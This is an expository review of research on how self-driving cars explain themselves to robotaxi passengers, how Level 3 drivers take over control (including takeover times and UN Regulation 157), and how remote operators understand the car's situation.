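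Much of the research on explanations is not about passengers. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) reviewed 135 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that only 67 specified who the explanations were for. The others were evidently written for engineers who want to know why a model made a prediction. Experiments that vary what people hear in a car, even a simulated one, are better evidence about passengers.

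### What the message contains

One early experiment on the content of a car's messages tested drivers rather than passengers. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 university students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator at Stanford. The car braked by itself for sudden hazards such as a jaywalker, and the students did the rest of the driving. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard no message.

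Students who heard about the obstacle rated the car more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. Their combined scores averaged 24.3, compared with 21.4 for the others, a difference of just over half a standard deviation. Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard the full sentence.

Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only about the car's action encouraged the students to leave the driving to a car that could only brake. If so, a true message caused over-reliance. But this was the only one of six driving measures on which the groups differed significantly, and the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance after correcting for the six tests.

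They also report that the full sentence made drivers anxious, which would be a reason to keep messages short, but the evidence is shaky. They state that a higher score means a more positive feeling, yet the full sentence got the higher score. Their test statistic also corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, not below 0.001 as they report.

A passenger does not have to steer while listening, so a longer sentence may be less of a burden. The kind of reason it gives may matter more than its length. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite work by Omeiza and colleagues in which people understood the car best when it explained why it had not done something else. At the cones, the car might say, "Not changing lanes yet because a van is alongside."

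### When the message comes

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) tested the timing of explanations with people whose only task was to ride. Thirty-two participants sat in a stationary Nissan facing projected roads while a simulated Level 4 system drove. Each took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive.

In one drive the car gave no explanations. In another, a voice explained each action seven seconds in advance, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." In a third, the explanation came within a second after the action. In the remaining drive, the car explained its proposed action and asked for permission, as in "Unclear lane lines, reroute?"

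Participants trusted the car most when it explained itself beforehand. The type of explanation accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust ratings, after allowing for differences between people. Average trust across the "before" and "after" drives was not significantly different from trust in the silent drive. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly either.

Timing may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Du and colleagues point out that three studies had favourable results with messages given before the car acted, while Körber and colleagues found no increase in trust when the explanation came after a request to take over. Participants in that experiment still felt they understood the system better, though.

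However, some of the difference in trust may come from the events themselves, because each of the four drives had different ones. In the "before" drive, the car slowed down for an oversized vehicle, while in the "after" drive it changed lanes to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly.

Also, the car can give seven seconds' notice only when it detects the problem early enough. If a worker steps out from behind a van, the car must brake before it has time to explain. The advice to explain beforehand therefore works for a planned lane change at the cones, but not for the sudden stops that probably puzzle passengers most.

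Asking for permission didn't help much. Participants rated the car that asked lower on both intelligence and trust than the one that explained its action in advance. This is another reason not to ask the taxi's passenger whether the lane is closed.

### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied mistaken explanations of error-free driving. They showed 232 people in the United States simulated driving videos lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each person watched nine scenarios in three versions, with identical driving but different spoken and written explanations.

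A correct explanation might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The version with a wrong reason mentioned a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. In the third version the action was wrong as well. It read "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road", while the car was slowing down for a pedestrian. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 and the share of answers that favoured relying on the car over taking control.

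| Measure | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Giving a wrong reason caused most of the drop in confidence, even when the car described its own action correctly. Confidence fell by about another half a point when the stated action was also wrong and acting on it would have caused a crash.

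Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that participants' confidence in the driving fell, since the driving never changed. But if a car announces a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, it may have misidentified the pedestrian, and a passenger could reasonably worry that it will misidentify something else. If a separate model wrote the announcement, however, the mistake may be only in the announcement, and the passenger has no way to know whether it is.

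These mistakes were also easy to spot. A passenger would probably accept "Stopping because the light is red" when the taxi was really braking for a worker, and would probably give a bad rating to a faithful explanation that named a pedestrian where there was only a cone. A company that chose explanations by rider satisfaction would therefore tend to select plausible ones, whether or not they were faithful.

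The experiment had no version without explanations, so it shows that correct explanations are better than wrong ones, but not whether they are better than none. Participants also watched the same drive three times, which may have made them notice the wording more than they would on a single real ride.

### Always, on request or only for surprises

Explanations of routine driving can reassure people who are new to automated cars, but Tekkesinoglu and colleagues conclude that such explanations quickly become overwhelming. They cite a study by Shen and colleagues in which people tended to want explanations more for near-crashes and emergencies than for ordinary driving. This fits with the timing experiment, which found no effect on workload, since participants heard only three explanations per drive.

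*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a car that announces every event with a more selective one. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 wore virtual-reality headsets that put them in the front passenger seat of a driverless car. At different times they watched the road, did a counting task on a phone with breaks for advertisements, or watched continuous video on the phone.

The researchers decided in advance whether the selective car would announce each event at once, announce it 20 seconds later, or stay silent. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, first for the car that announced everything and then for the selective car.

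| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car's response | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.7 / 1.5 | 4.7 / 2.4 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.9 / 1.6 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate message | 1.9 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 5.9 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed message | 4.0 / 2.6 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
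| Blocked drop-off point | Continuous video | Delayed message | 4.3 / 2.5 | 5.1 / 4.8 |
| Mild slowdown | Continuous video | Silent | 4.4 / 2.2 | 3.6 / 2.4 |

Delaying a message made it much less disruptive without significantly reducing its usefulness. This qualifies the finding that explanations should come early. A passenger may want advance notice of a sudden manoeuvre, but news about the drop-off point can wait until they pause what they are doing.

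Silence was more of a trade-off. Participants felt less interrupted but lost messages they found useful, even when they were watching the road and could see the pedestrian themselves. One said that hearing about an event "confirms that the car noticed the event too."

One result suggests caution in interpreting small differences in these ratings. For the emergency vehicle, both cars played the same message at the same moment, yet participants rated it about half a point more disruptive in the selective car. A voice may be more noticeable during a quiet ride, or the difference may be due to chance.

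Average trust was almost identical, at 4.95 for the car that announced everything and 4.96 for the selective one, but people differed widely in which car they trusted more. The more they had trusted automated cars before the experiment, the more their trust ratings favoured the selective car, with a correlation of 0.72. People who distrusted such cars tended to prefer the one that announced everything.

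In the virtual-reality experiment, prior experience of automated cars made no significant difference to which car people preferred, although only eight participants had any. This complicates Li and colleagues' advice to adjust the detail to a person's experience, since experienced riders may still want to be told that the car has detected a pedestrian.

While participants watched the road, their pupils widened more during the events when the car was silent. Pupils widen with effort and arousal, so people who said they did not feel interrupted may still have been working harder to check what the car was doing. But pupils also respond to light, and a voice may have changed how much light reached people's eyes by changing where they looked.

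Explanations can alarm people as well as interrupt them. For example, "Braking to avoid a collision" may reveal a danger that a passenger who was reading had not noticed. But Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldman and Bustin in which explaining both the risk and the car's next move made people enjoy the automated driving more and made them less willing to take over. Telling passengers how the car will respond to a danger may keep the explanation from frightening them.

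Explaining only on request would avoid most interruptions and let curious passengers ask follow-up questions, but passengers would have to notice that something is worth asking about. The best default is probably a short, unprompted message when the car does something for a reason the passenger may not see, with more detail on request and a setting for people who want to hear about everything.

### More trust without better judgement

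The four experiments above all report something about trust or attitudes to the car, but they asked quite different questions.

| Experiment | Comfort | Stated trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Feeling anxious, annoyed or frustrated | Whether the car seemed intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable | Only indirectly, through driving errors |
| Du and colleagues | Feeling fearful, afraid, anxious or uneasy | Six qualities, including competence and predictability | Not measured |
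| Kaufman and colleagues | Comfort relying on the car | Confidence in its driving | A hypothetical choice between the car and oneself |
| Hamid and colleagues | Feeling interrupted | Trust in the decision to speak or stay silent | Not measured |

None of these studies tested participants' understanding, for example by stopping the simulation and asking what the car would do next. Measuring satisfaction is a poor substitute, since people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood.

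Different measures of trust can give different results, even within one experiment. In the timing experiment, participants rated the car that asked for permission significantly lower on trust than the car that explained beforehand, but when they ranked the four drives by trust, they ranked the two about equally. Trust ratings also correlated strongly (0.78) with how much participants liked the car, so the questionnaire may partly have measured liking.

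Whether an explanation improves judgement is a separate matter. A simple measure is

judgement = share who rely on the car when it can cope − share who rely on it when it cannot

Suppose that without explanations, 60% of people rely on the car in situations it can handle and 40% rely on it in situations it can't. If an explanation raises these shares to 80% and 60%, people trust the car more, but the difference is still 20 percentage points, so they are no better at telling the situations apart. More of them also now rely on the car when it will fail.

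The experiment with wrong explanations comes close to showing this effect. When the explanation changed from wrong to right, the share of people willing to rely on the car rose from 16% to 37%, although the car drove the same way. But the car drove properly in every scenario the researchers analysed, so they could measure only the first share in the formula. To measure the second, they would have needed scenes in which the car was about to fail.

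Participants were less willing to rely on the car in more dangerous scenes. At the same level of danger, they were more willing to rely on it when the driving was difficult. They may have thought a computer would handle a hard manoeuvre better than they could. Since the car never failed, the experiment can't show whether they were right.

There is some evidence from outside driving that explanations can mislead people. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believed the system anyway.

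A car could instead try to lower people's trust when it is unsure. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people who received information about the car's uncertainty trusted it less. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust. It may be, but neither lower nor higher trust proves good judgement. Du and colleagues also contradict this account of the result, listing the same experiment among those in which such information increased trust.

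Calibration also means something different for a taxi passenger than for a driver. The passenger can't take the wheel, but they can press a button to end the trip, call for help, or choose another way to travel next time. Experiments with passengers should therefore measure whether explanations help them do these things at the right moments.

People wrote the explanations in all four experiments, and a recorded or synthetic voice read them aloud. The results therefore do not show how passengers respond when a language model generates explanations during the ride, perhaps with mistakes that nobody in the car can detect.

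### What robotaxi riders see and hear

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) gives the fullest description of what real passengers receive. It contains the passenger safety plan that the robotaxi company submitted to California's utilities regulator in January. Screens in the car show the arrival time and destination details, and give instructions if something interrupts the trip. Passengers can use the screens to start the ride, ask the car to pull over, lock the doors or call support. A safety video plays automatically at the start of a rider's first trip.

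If a passenger presses the button to pull over, the car confirms the request on the screen and through the speakers, and tells them it is looking for a safe place. Without this confirmation, a passenger might think the button had failed, because the car may drive on for a while before it stops.

The screen also explains some unexpected behaviour. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that stops for longer than usual, displays "Yielding to pedestrians!" and shows where the pedestrians are. The car speaks such reasons aloud only if riders turn on the "assistive audio" setting, so by default a passenger looking at a phone may miss the reason for a stop.

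Waymo presents the audio setting as particularly helpful for people with vision disabilities, who may be unable to see the cones, the worker or the screen. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision participants said they already trust other people to drive them every day. This made a driverless car seem less strange to some of them, though their trust in it had limits. The study concludes that timely explanations and consistent behaviour are critical to keeping their confidence.

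Passengers can reach Waymo's support staff through the car's screen or by phone, chat or email. Waymo says staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. Staff can see live information about the trip and can call the passenger without being contacted first, for example about an unfastened seat belt. They are separate from the remote assistants who answer the car's questions, although both teams may become involved when something interrupts a trip.

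Remote assistants usually answer the car within seconds, so the taxi at the cones may have moved on before anyone picks up the passenger's call. Only the car's screen or voice can realistically explain a stop that short. Passenger support matters more during long stops, but an event that strands many cars would also produce many calls at once, and the typical answering time would then be a poor guide to how long passengers would wait.

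Waymo's staff can also play messages to people outside the car, including one that says the car can't move at the moment but help is on the way. The same message would suit a passenger stuck at the cones.

In a study by Wiegand and colleagues, which Tekkesinoglu and colleagues summarise, participants asked for explanations when the car stopped unexpectedly, stopped abruptly during a turn, suddenly changed speed, or made an unnecessary lane change that nearly led to a collision. Such events don't necessarily injure anyone, but they caused a great deal of frustration. Participants also wanted to influence the car, for instance by telling it that a pedestrian was not going to cross.

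Waymo says it runs studies with riders and collects feedback from public trips. In its plan, the company describes features that came out of this work but doesn't report how many riders understood why their car had stopped. Regulators would learn more from that figure than from a list of features.

### Riders who do not answer

All of these messages work only if the passenger is awake. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (July 2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who took a robotaxi home late at night from a friend's birthday party in 2025. He remembers soft music playing, and then Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK.

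Falling asleep in a driverless taxi is reasonable and does not necessarily mean that the passenger is over-relying on the car. It becomes a problem when the passenger needs to respond, most obviously when it is time to get out. A human taxi driver could turn round, raise their voice and look more closely at the passenger, while remote staff have to rely on cameras and speakers.

Under Waymo's plan, support staff contact the emergency services if they see an apparent medical event that needs them. On camera, a passenger in a deep sleep may look much like one who has lost consciousness. If the passenger doesn't reply, staff can't easily tell the difference, so the cautious choice is to call the emergency services.

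Staff should have a low threshold for calling, because missing a medical emergency is much worse than making a needless call. If it is a thousand times as bad, they should call whenever the chance of an emergency is greater than one in a thousand. Most of their calls would then be false alarms, even if they made every decision correctly.

False alarms occupy crews who may be needed at a real emergency elsewhere. Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month by January 2026. If the passenger failed to respond at the end of one ride in 10,000, staff would have to decide about 100 times a month whether to call emergency services.

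Better ways of waking people would reduce the number of calls without making staff less cautious. Waymo's cars already turn on the cabin lights at drop-off and can send notifications to the rider's phone. Vibration might also help. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues note that motors in a car seat can cause sudden spikes in attention. This is a drawback when the motors signal gradual changes in the car's uncertainty, but it could suit a sleeping passenger.

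### Where simulators and real rides part ways

Some passengers feel safe enough to fall asleep in driverless cars, which is hard to reconcile with what people say in experiments. Even with correct explanations, only 37% of answers in the video experiment favoured relying on the car. Yet large numbers of people pay for driverless rides on real streets.

Robotaxi riders differ from the video participants, since people who distrust robotaxis can simply avoid them. The researchers also modelled their videos on situations that often lead to crashes, whereas most taxi rides are uneventful. Most of the video participants preferred the option of taking control, which robotaxi passengers don't have. The participants' answers are useful for comparing explanations, but they are a poor guide to how many people will ride in robotaxis.

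Participants in the timing experiment also knew that nothing could hit them, unlike passengers in real traffic. Their average anxiety was only 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, so explanations had little fear to relieve. The finding that explanations did not reduce anxiety may therefore not hold for a passenger whose taxi has just braked hard in front of a lorry.

The simulator in that experiment also didn't move, and neither did the one at Stanford, where the researchers added a braking sound to make up for the missing motion. In a real car, the passenger feels a hard stop before any spoken explanation can finish. This could make the stop more alarming, or prompt the passenger to look up and see the cause.

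The people in these experiments were mostly young, with average ages between 21 and 27. Older passengers may need something different. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite one study in which sound made the journey easier for elderly users, and another in which elderly drivers trusted the car most when a voice explained its actions in advance.

Real cars also make mistakes. Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that some passengers have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. But the researchers in the video experiment removed three scenarios because the car had driven imperfectly, and in the timing experiment the car always acted reasonably. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues identify explanations after near misses and crashes as a gap in the research. After one of these events, a passenger will want to know what went wrong and whether it could happen again during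 the ride, and the car may not have the information to answer either question.

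## Handing control to the person in the driver's seat: simulator and road experiments

A taxi passenger who doesn't understand why the car has stopped can wait, but the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car may have to take over after several minutes of reading or watching a film. For example, the car might be travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway when it detects cones across its lane and issues a takeover request, and the person may then have to steer round them.

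### From the alarm to stable driving

In experiments that gave drivers five to seven seconds' warning to take over, the drivers were looking at a tablet when the alarm sounded. On average, they looked at the road within a second and had their hands on the wheel less than a second after that. They began to brake or steer two to four seconds after the alarm.

After touching the wheel, the driver has to understand the situation before starting to steer. This means seeing that the cones close the lane, judging how far away the cones are, checking whether the next lane is free, and deciding whether to brake or move over. Researchers can't record this step directly, so they infer it from glances at the mirrors and how well the person then drives.

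*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes the first seconds after the driver takes over as a period of elevated risk, in which the driver's mental state changes rapidly. The researchers put motion sensors on the pedals and steering wheel of a simulator to record how people drive during those seconds.

A driver can therefore be holding the wheel without being ready to drive. Sensors in the wheel can detect hands, but not whether the driver knows about the van in the next lane. If the system switched off at the first touch, it would often give control to someone who was still looking for the problem.

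Some people are also much slower than the averages above. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. After a very distracting task, it took three to four seconds for 90% of them to look at the road, six to seven seconds to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and seven to eight seconds to switch the system off.

### Five seconds' warning compared with seven

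Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) ran the best-known experiment on warning times, reported in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a moving simulator while the car drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. They did a visual search task on a screen and had been told that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. Then a vehicle in front swerved away, revealing a crash that blocked the lane. At that moment a tone sounded and an icon lit up, five or seven seconds before the car would have hit the wreck.

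Another group drove the same route manually, without an alarm. The table gives average times, measured from the alarm, and the average of each driver's highest acceleration, which combines braking and swerving.

| Time to the crash | First braking | First steering | Hardest acceleration after automated driving | Hardest acceleration in manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.06 s | 2.27 s | 6.8 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
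| 7 seconds | 3.10 s | 3.65 s | 5.7 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given two more seconds started to brake about one second later, so they used half the extra time to look and decide and had the rest for the manoeuvre. More of them steered round the crash, and fewer braked. In the five-second group, three drivers either stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

Drivers who took over from automation with seven seconds' warning manoeuvred about twice as hard as manual drivers who had only five, so the two extra seconds did not make up for having been disengaged from driving. Only a minority of those who changed lanes after automated driving looked over their shoulder first. The middle lane was always empty, but if there had been a car in the blind spot, some of them might have hit it.

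The groups were small, with 28 people in the automated condition and 13 in the manual one after exclusions. The difference in acceleration was statistically significant between automated and manual driving, but not between five and seven seconds' warning. The evidence that automation makes the next manoeuvre rougher is therefore stronger than the evidence that seven seconds' warning is enough to prevent this.

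### Why the average is a poor guide

Most takeovers need not be emergencies. A car that can drive itself only on motorways has to hand over control at every exit, which it can predict well in advance. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied such non-urgent takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Their 26 participants travelled at a simulated 70 mph, with and without another task to do, and resumed control in their own time. Responses took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers plan for this whole range, not only the average.

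The slowest driver may have been able to respond sooner, since someone who knows there is no hurry may finish reading a paragraph before taking over. These times show how long people take when they aren't rushed, so they are useful for designing a handover before a motorway exit but not one prompted by a crash ahead.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall. Even the longest is a group average, so some people in that group were slower. Two of the same researchers stress this in a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), and describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

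In Gold and colleagues' study, drivers given seven seconds' warning first steered after 3.65 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about one driver in 40 would start to steer more than 6.3 seconds after the alarm, less than a second before reaching the wreck. The real proportion may be higher, because takeover times have a longer tail on the slow side than a bell curve.

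Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread grows with the average, with a correlation of 0.82. A designer who adds a fixed margin to the average will therefore leave too little time in the conditions that slow people down most. The table gives the average effect of several such conditions, from experiments that changed only one thing at a time. Rows marked with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies.

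| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

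The top row confirms that drivers take longer to take over when they have more warning. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers took over after 1.14 seconds on average when given three seconds' warning, and after 3.04 seconds when given seven. A short takeover time may therefore mean that the driver was frightened rather than that the system was well designed.

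Many published takeover times are shorter than they would be on the road because the participants had practice. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), for example, each participant took over nine times, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began, so they knew an alarm was coming soon. The owner of a Level 3 car might go for weeks without an urgent request.

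Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Zhang and colleagues found that the realism of the simulator made no significant difference to takeover time. However, they grouped real cars with moving-platform simulators, and 40 of the 45 studies in that category used simulators, so the comparison provides little evidence about takeover time on real roads.

### How far the car travels in the meantime

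At 60 km/h a car covers 16.7 metres every second, and at 130 km/h it covers 36.1. Multiplying these speeds by the takeover times gives the distances below.

| Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s (fastest unhurried takeover) | 32 m | 69 m |
| 2.72 s (average across the 129 studies) | 45 m | 98 m |
| 7 s (a common warning time) | 117 m | 253 m |
| 25.7 s (slowest unhurried takeover) | 428 m | 928 m |

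If the car warned its driver seven seconds before reaching the cones and then kept driving, the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would resume control 311 metres past them at 60 km/h and 675 metres past them at 130 km/h. That driver would presumably have hurried if the cones had been in sight. But designers can't rely on this, because the car doesn't detect whether its driver is reading, asleep or ill.

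The driver also needs room to stop. If T is the warning time, v the speed and a the braking rate, the driver has to start braking no later than

T − v/(2a)

seconds after the alarm. Take a as 5 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of what good tyres can manage on a dry road. With seven seconds' warning, the limit is 5.3 seconds at 60 km/h but only 3.4 seconds at 130. A driver who takes four seconds to respond can therefore stop comfortably in a traffic jam, but at full motorway speed has to brake harder than this or change lanes without much time to look.

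The simplest remedy is to ask the driver earlier. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) explores adjusting the warning time, so that a car might, for instance, ask sooner when its driver is absorbed in something. But the range of the car's sensors limits how much warning it can give of an obstacle that nobody has reported.

### What to put in the request

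A takeover request can be a bare alarm, or it can also give the reason, the location of the danger or an instruction. Many experiments use little more than the alarm. In the experiment on adjusting the warning time, drivers heard three beeps and saw "Please Take Over!" at the top left of the windscreen. *When Context Dominates* (2026) used a recorded voice asking the driver to take control of the vehicle.

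Zhang and colleagues counted tones and speech together as auditory requests, so the evidence that sound speeds people up doesn't show that words do. They also compared requests that indicate where the hazard is with requests that don't, but they didn't single out the difference as significant or noteworthy. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because takeover time is a poor test of one. A driver who hears "left lane blocked" might start to steer no sooner but choose the right direction.

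Evidence on giving drivers a reason is mostly indirect. The Stanford students who heard why their car was braking were already steering when the message came, and the drivers in Körber and colleagues' study got their explanation only after the request to take over. So neither experiment shows that giving a reason during an urgent request leads to a safer manoeuvre.

At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "Take over" lasts less than a second. "Take over. Cones close the right lane. Move left when clear" lasts 4.4 seconds, and a car at 130 km/h travels 159 metres in that time. The driver can look up and grasp the wheel while listening, so not all of this time is lost. But by the formula above, a driver who waited for the end of the message before braking would be a second too late to stop without braking harder than 5 m/s². The words after "Take over" should therefore be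 useful even if the driver stops listening halfway.

Text on a screen in the centre of the car has a different drawback, since the driver can't read it and watch the road at the same time. A message on the windscreen reduces this problem if it is short enough to read at a glance. Speech is no use to a driver who can't hear it, so *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) tested visual signals, vibration and a combination of the two. It varied the information in the request separately from the type of signal. Vibration can easily convey urgency and perhaps a direction, but it can hardly convey a specific reason such as roadworks.

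An instruction can also be wrong. The car hands over control because it has reached its limits, so it may be unable to detect why the scene is difficult or which way is clear. "Move left" could send a driver who has not checked the mirrors into the path of the van. "Check left" would be safer and would address the missing shoulder checks in Gold and colleagues' experiment, although it would need testing.

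Staged warnings avoid much of this conflict when the car can predict the handover. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which a request began with a 60-second countdown. People took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3, so even someone two standard deviations slower than average would have had about 20 seconds left. Before a motorway exit, a car could start with a full sentence such as "Your exit is in two minutes, please get ready to drive" and sound the bare alarm only if the driver doesn't respond.

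The car at the cones might be able to do the same if the road authority had put the lane closure on a digital map. This would probably help the driver more than any rewording of a seven-second alarm.

Language models could fit the wording to the scene and the driver. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* cites work on language models that chat with Level 3 drivers to keep them from tiring, and on models that let passengers negotiate with the car. Chatting with drivers might shorten a later takeover, given how much longer they take to respond when their eyes have been closed. In both uses, the model has time to compose its sentences. In an urgent request it has very little, and an invented detail could do the most harm there. It therefore seems sensible to use fixed wording for the alarm and a language model for the conversation before and after it, but experiments with drivers still need to test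 this argument from timing.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving Level 3 systems in countries that apply it. It covers systems for motorways and similar roads, where there are no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

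The regulation calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. The cones therefore count as an unplanned event, unless the car already had information about them when the driver switched the system on.

When the takeover request begins, any on-board display that the driver was using for something else, like watching a film, must switch off automatically. The rule doesn't cover a phone in the driver's hand, although handheld devices are among the things that delay takeovers most. The system must also operate equipment that the driver needs to resume control, such as the wipers, lights and windscreen demister. The driver can override the system at any time.

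If the driver doesn't take over, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, the regulation's term for the procedure that leads to a minimal risk condition. The car may stop on the hard shoulder, in an emergency lane or beside the road, but it may also stop in the slowest lane or its own lane, which can leave it stationary in motorway traffic.

The system must also keep driving safely while it waits for the driver. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision, the system performs an emergency manoeuvre itself. More generally, it must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

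Many simulator experiments leave this protection out. In Gold and colleagues' scenario, a driver who did nothing would have hit the wreck, whereas a car that met the regulation should have braked for it. These experiments therefore overstate how often slow drivers would crash in an approved car. They still apply to drivers who respond quickly but badly, because a hasty swerve overrides the system that might have stopped the car safely.

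The regulation also requires a data recorder that lets investigators reconstruct the exchanges between the system and the driver. After a crash, they should be able to find out whether the car asked the driver to take over and whether the driver responded, but not whether the driver understood what was happening.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Carmakers have largely stopped selling the Level 3 cars this research was meant for. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, only BMW (7 Series) and Mercedes-Benz (S-Class and EQS) offered a Level 3 option in early 2026. Both have since removed it.

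Mercedes' Drive Pilot system received German approval at the end of 2021 and reached Nevada and California in 2023. It worked only in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, on roads Mercedes had mapped in detail. It cost between €5,000 and €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手"判死刑"！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Mercedes' technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said in November that being first with a technology doesn't mean it meets customers' needs. The company now plans to skip Level 3 and expects to mass-produce Level 4 cars after 2030.

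BMW launched its Personal Pilot L3, which worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, in March 2024 for €6,000. BMW left it out of the updated 7 Series in spring 2026 because too few people wanted it. The company is still developing the technology, Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in February 2025 but shelved it before it reached customers, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

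These companies cite cost, weak demand and the small number of situations in which the systems worked. None blames unsafe takeovers, but the difficulty of handing over control at speed may partly explain why the systems worked in so few situations. A slow traffic jam gives an inattentive driver far more room for error than an open motorway, but it is also where drivers gain least from a self-driving car.

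China is slowly moving in the other direction. It granted its first conditional Level 3 approvals in December 2025 and introduced mandatory safety standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in August 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). As of October, it had approved two models, one from Changan's Deepal brand and one from BAIC's Arcfox. Private buyers reportedly can't get either model with the Level 3 feature, because selected operators run the cars on designated roads, at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and 80 km/h in Beijing (新浪汽车, *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售*, 2026). Changan expects mass production in 2027 (Gasgoo, *Zhao Fei*, 2026).

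In Europe and the United States, more capable Level 2 driving is replacing Level 3. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that from spring 2027, Mercedes will offer American drivers a hands-free system that steers, overtakes and changes lanes on approved motorways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h). The driver still has to supervise it throughout.

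Constant supervision should make takeovers faster, but the advantage may be modest. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average takeover time was 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. The studies also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of watching the road. At 85 mph, a car travels about 81 metres in 2.14 seconds, and a Level 2 driver who has stopped paying attention isn't guaranteed a warning before needing to take over.

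## What remote operators understand and decide: experiments with operator workstations

Unlike a driver who has just looked up from a film, a remote operator, whether a remote assistant or a remote driver, has not been in the car. The operator works from an office and may have been helping a car in another city a minute earlier. When the taxi at the cones asks whether the lane is closed, the operator has to work out where the car is, why it has stopped and what it plans to do next.

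### Joining a scene already under way

Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, explain that remote operators can't feel the car accelerate or climb a slope, can't hear the street, and find it harder to judge speed and depth on a screen. Driving with a wheel and pedals under these conditions takes a lot of concentration, so they designed a tablet interface on which the operator picks a command such as "Bypass from Left" and the car does the steering.

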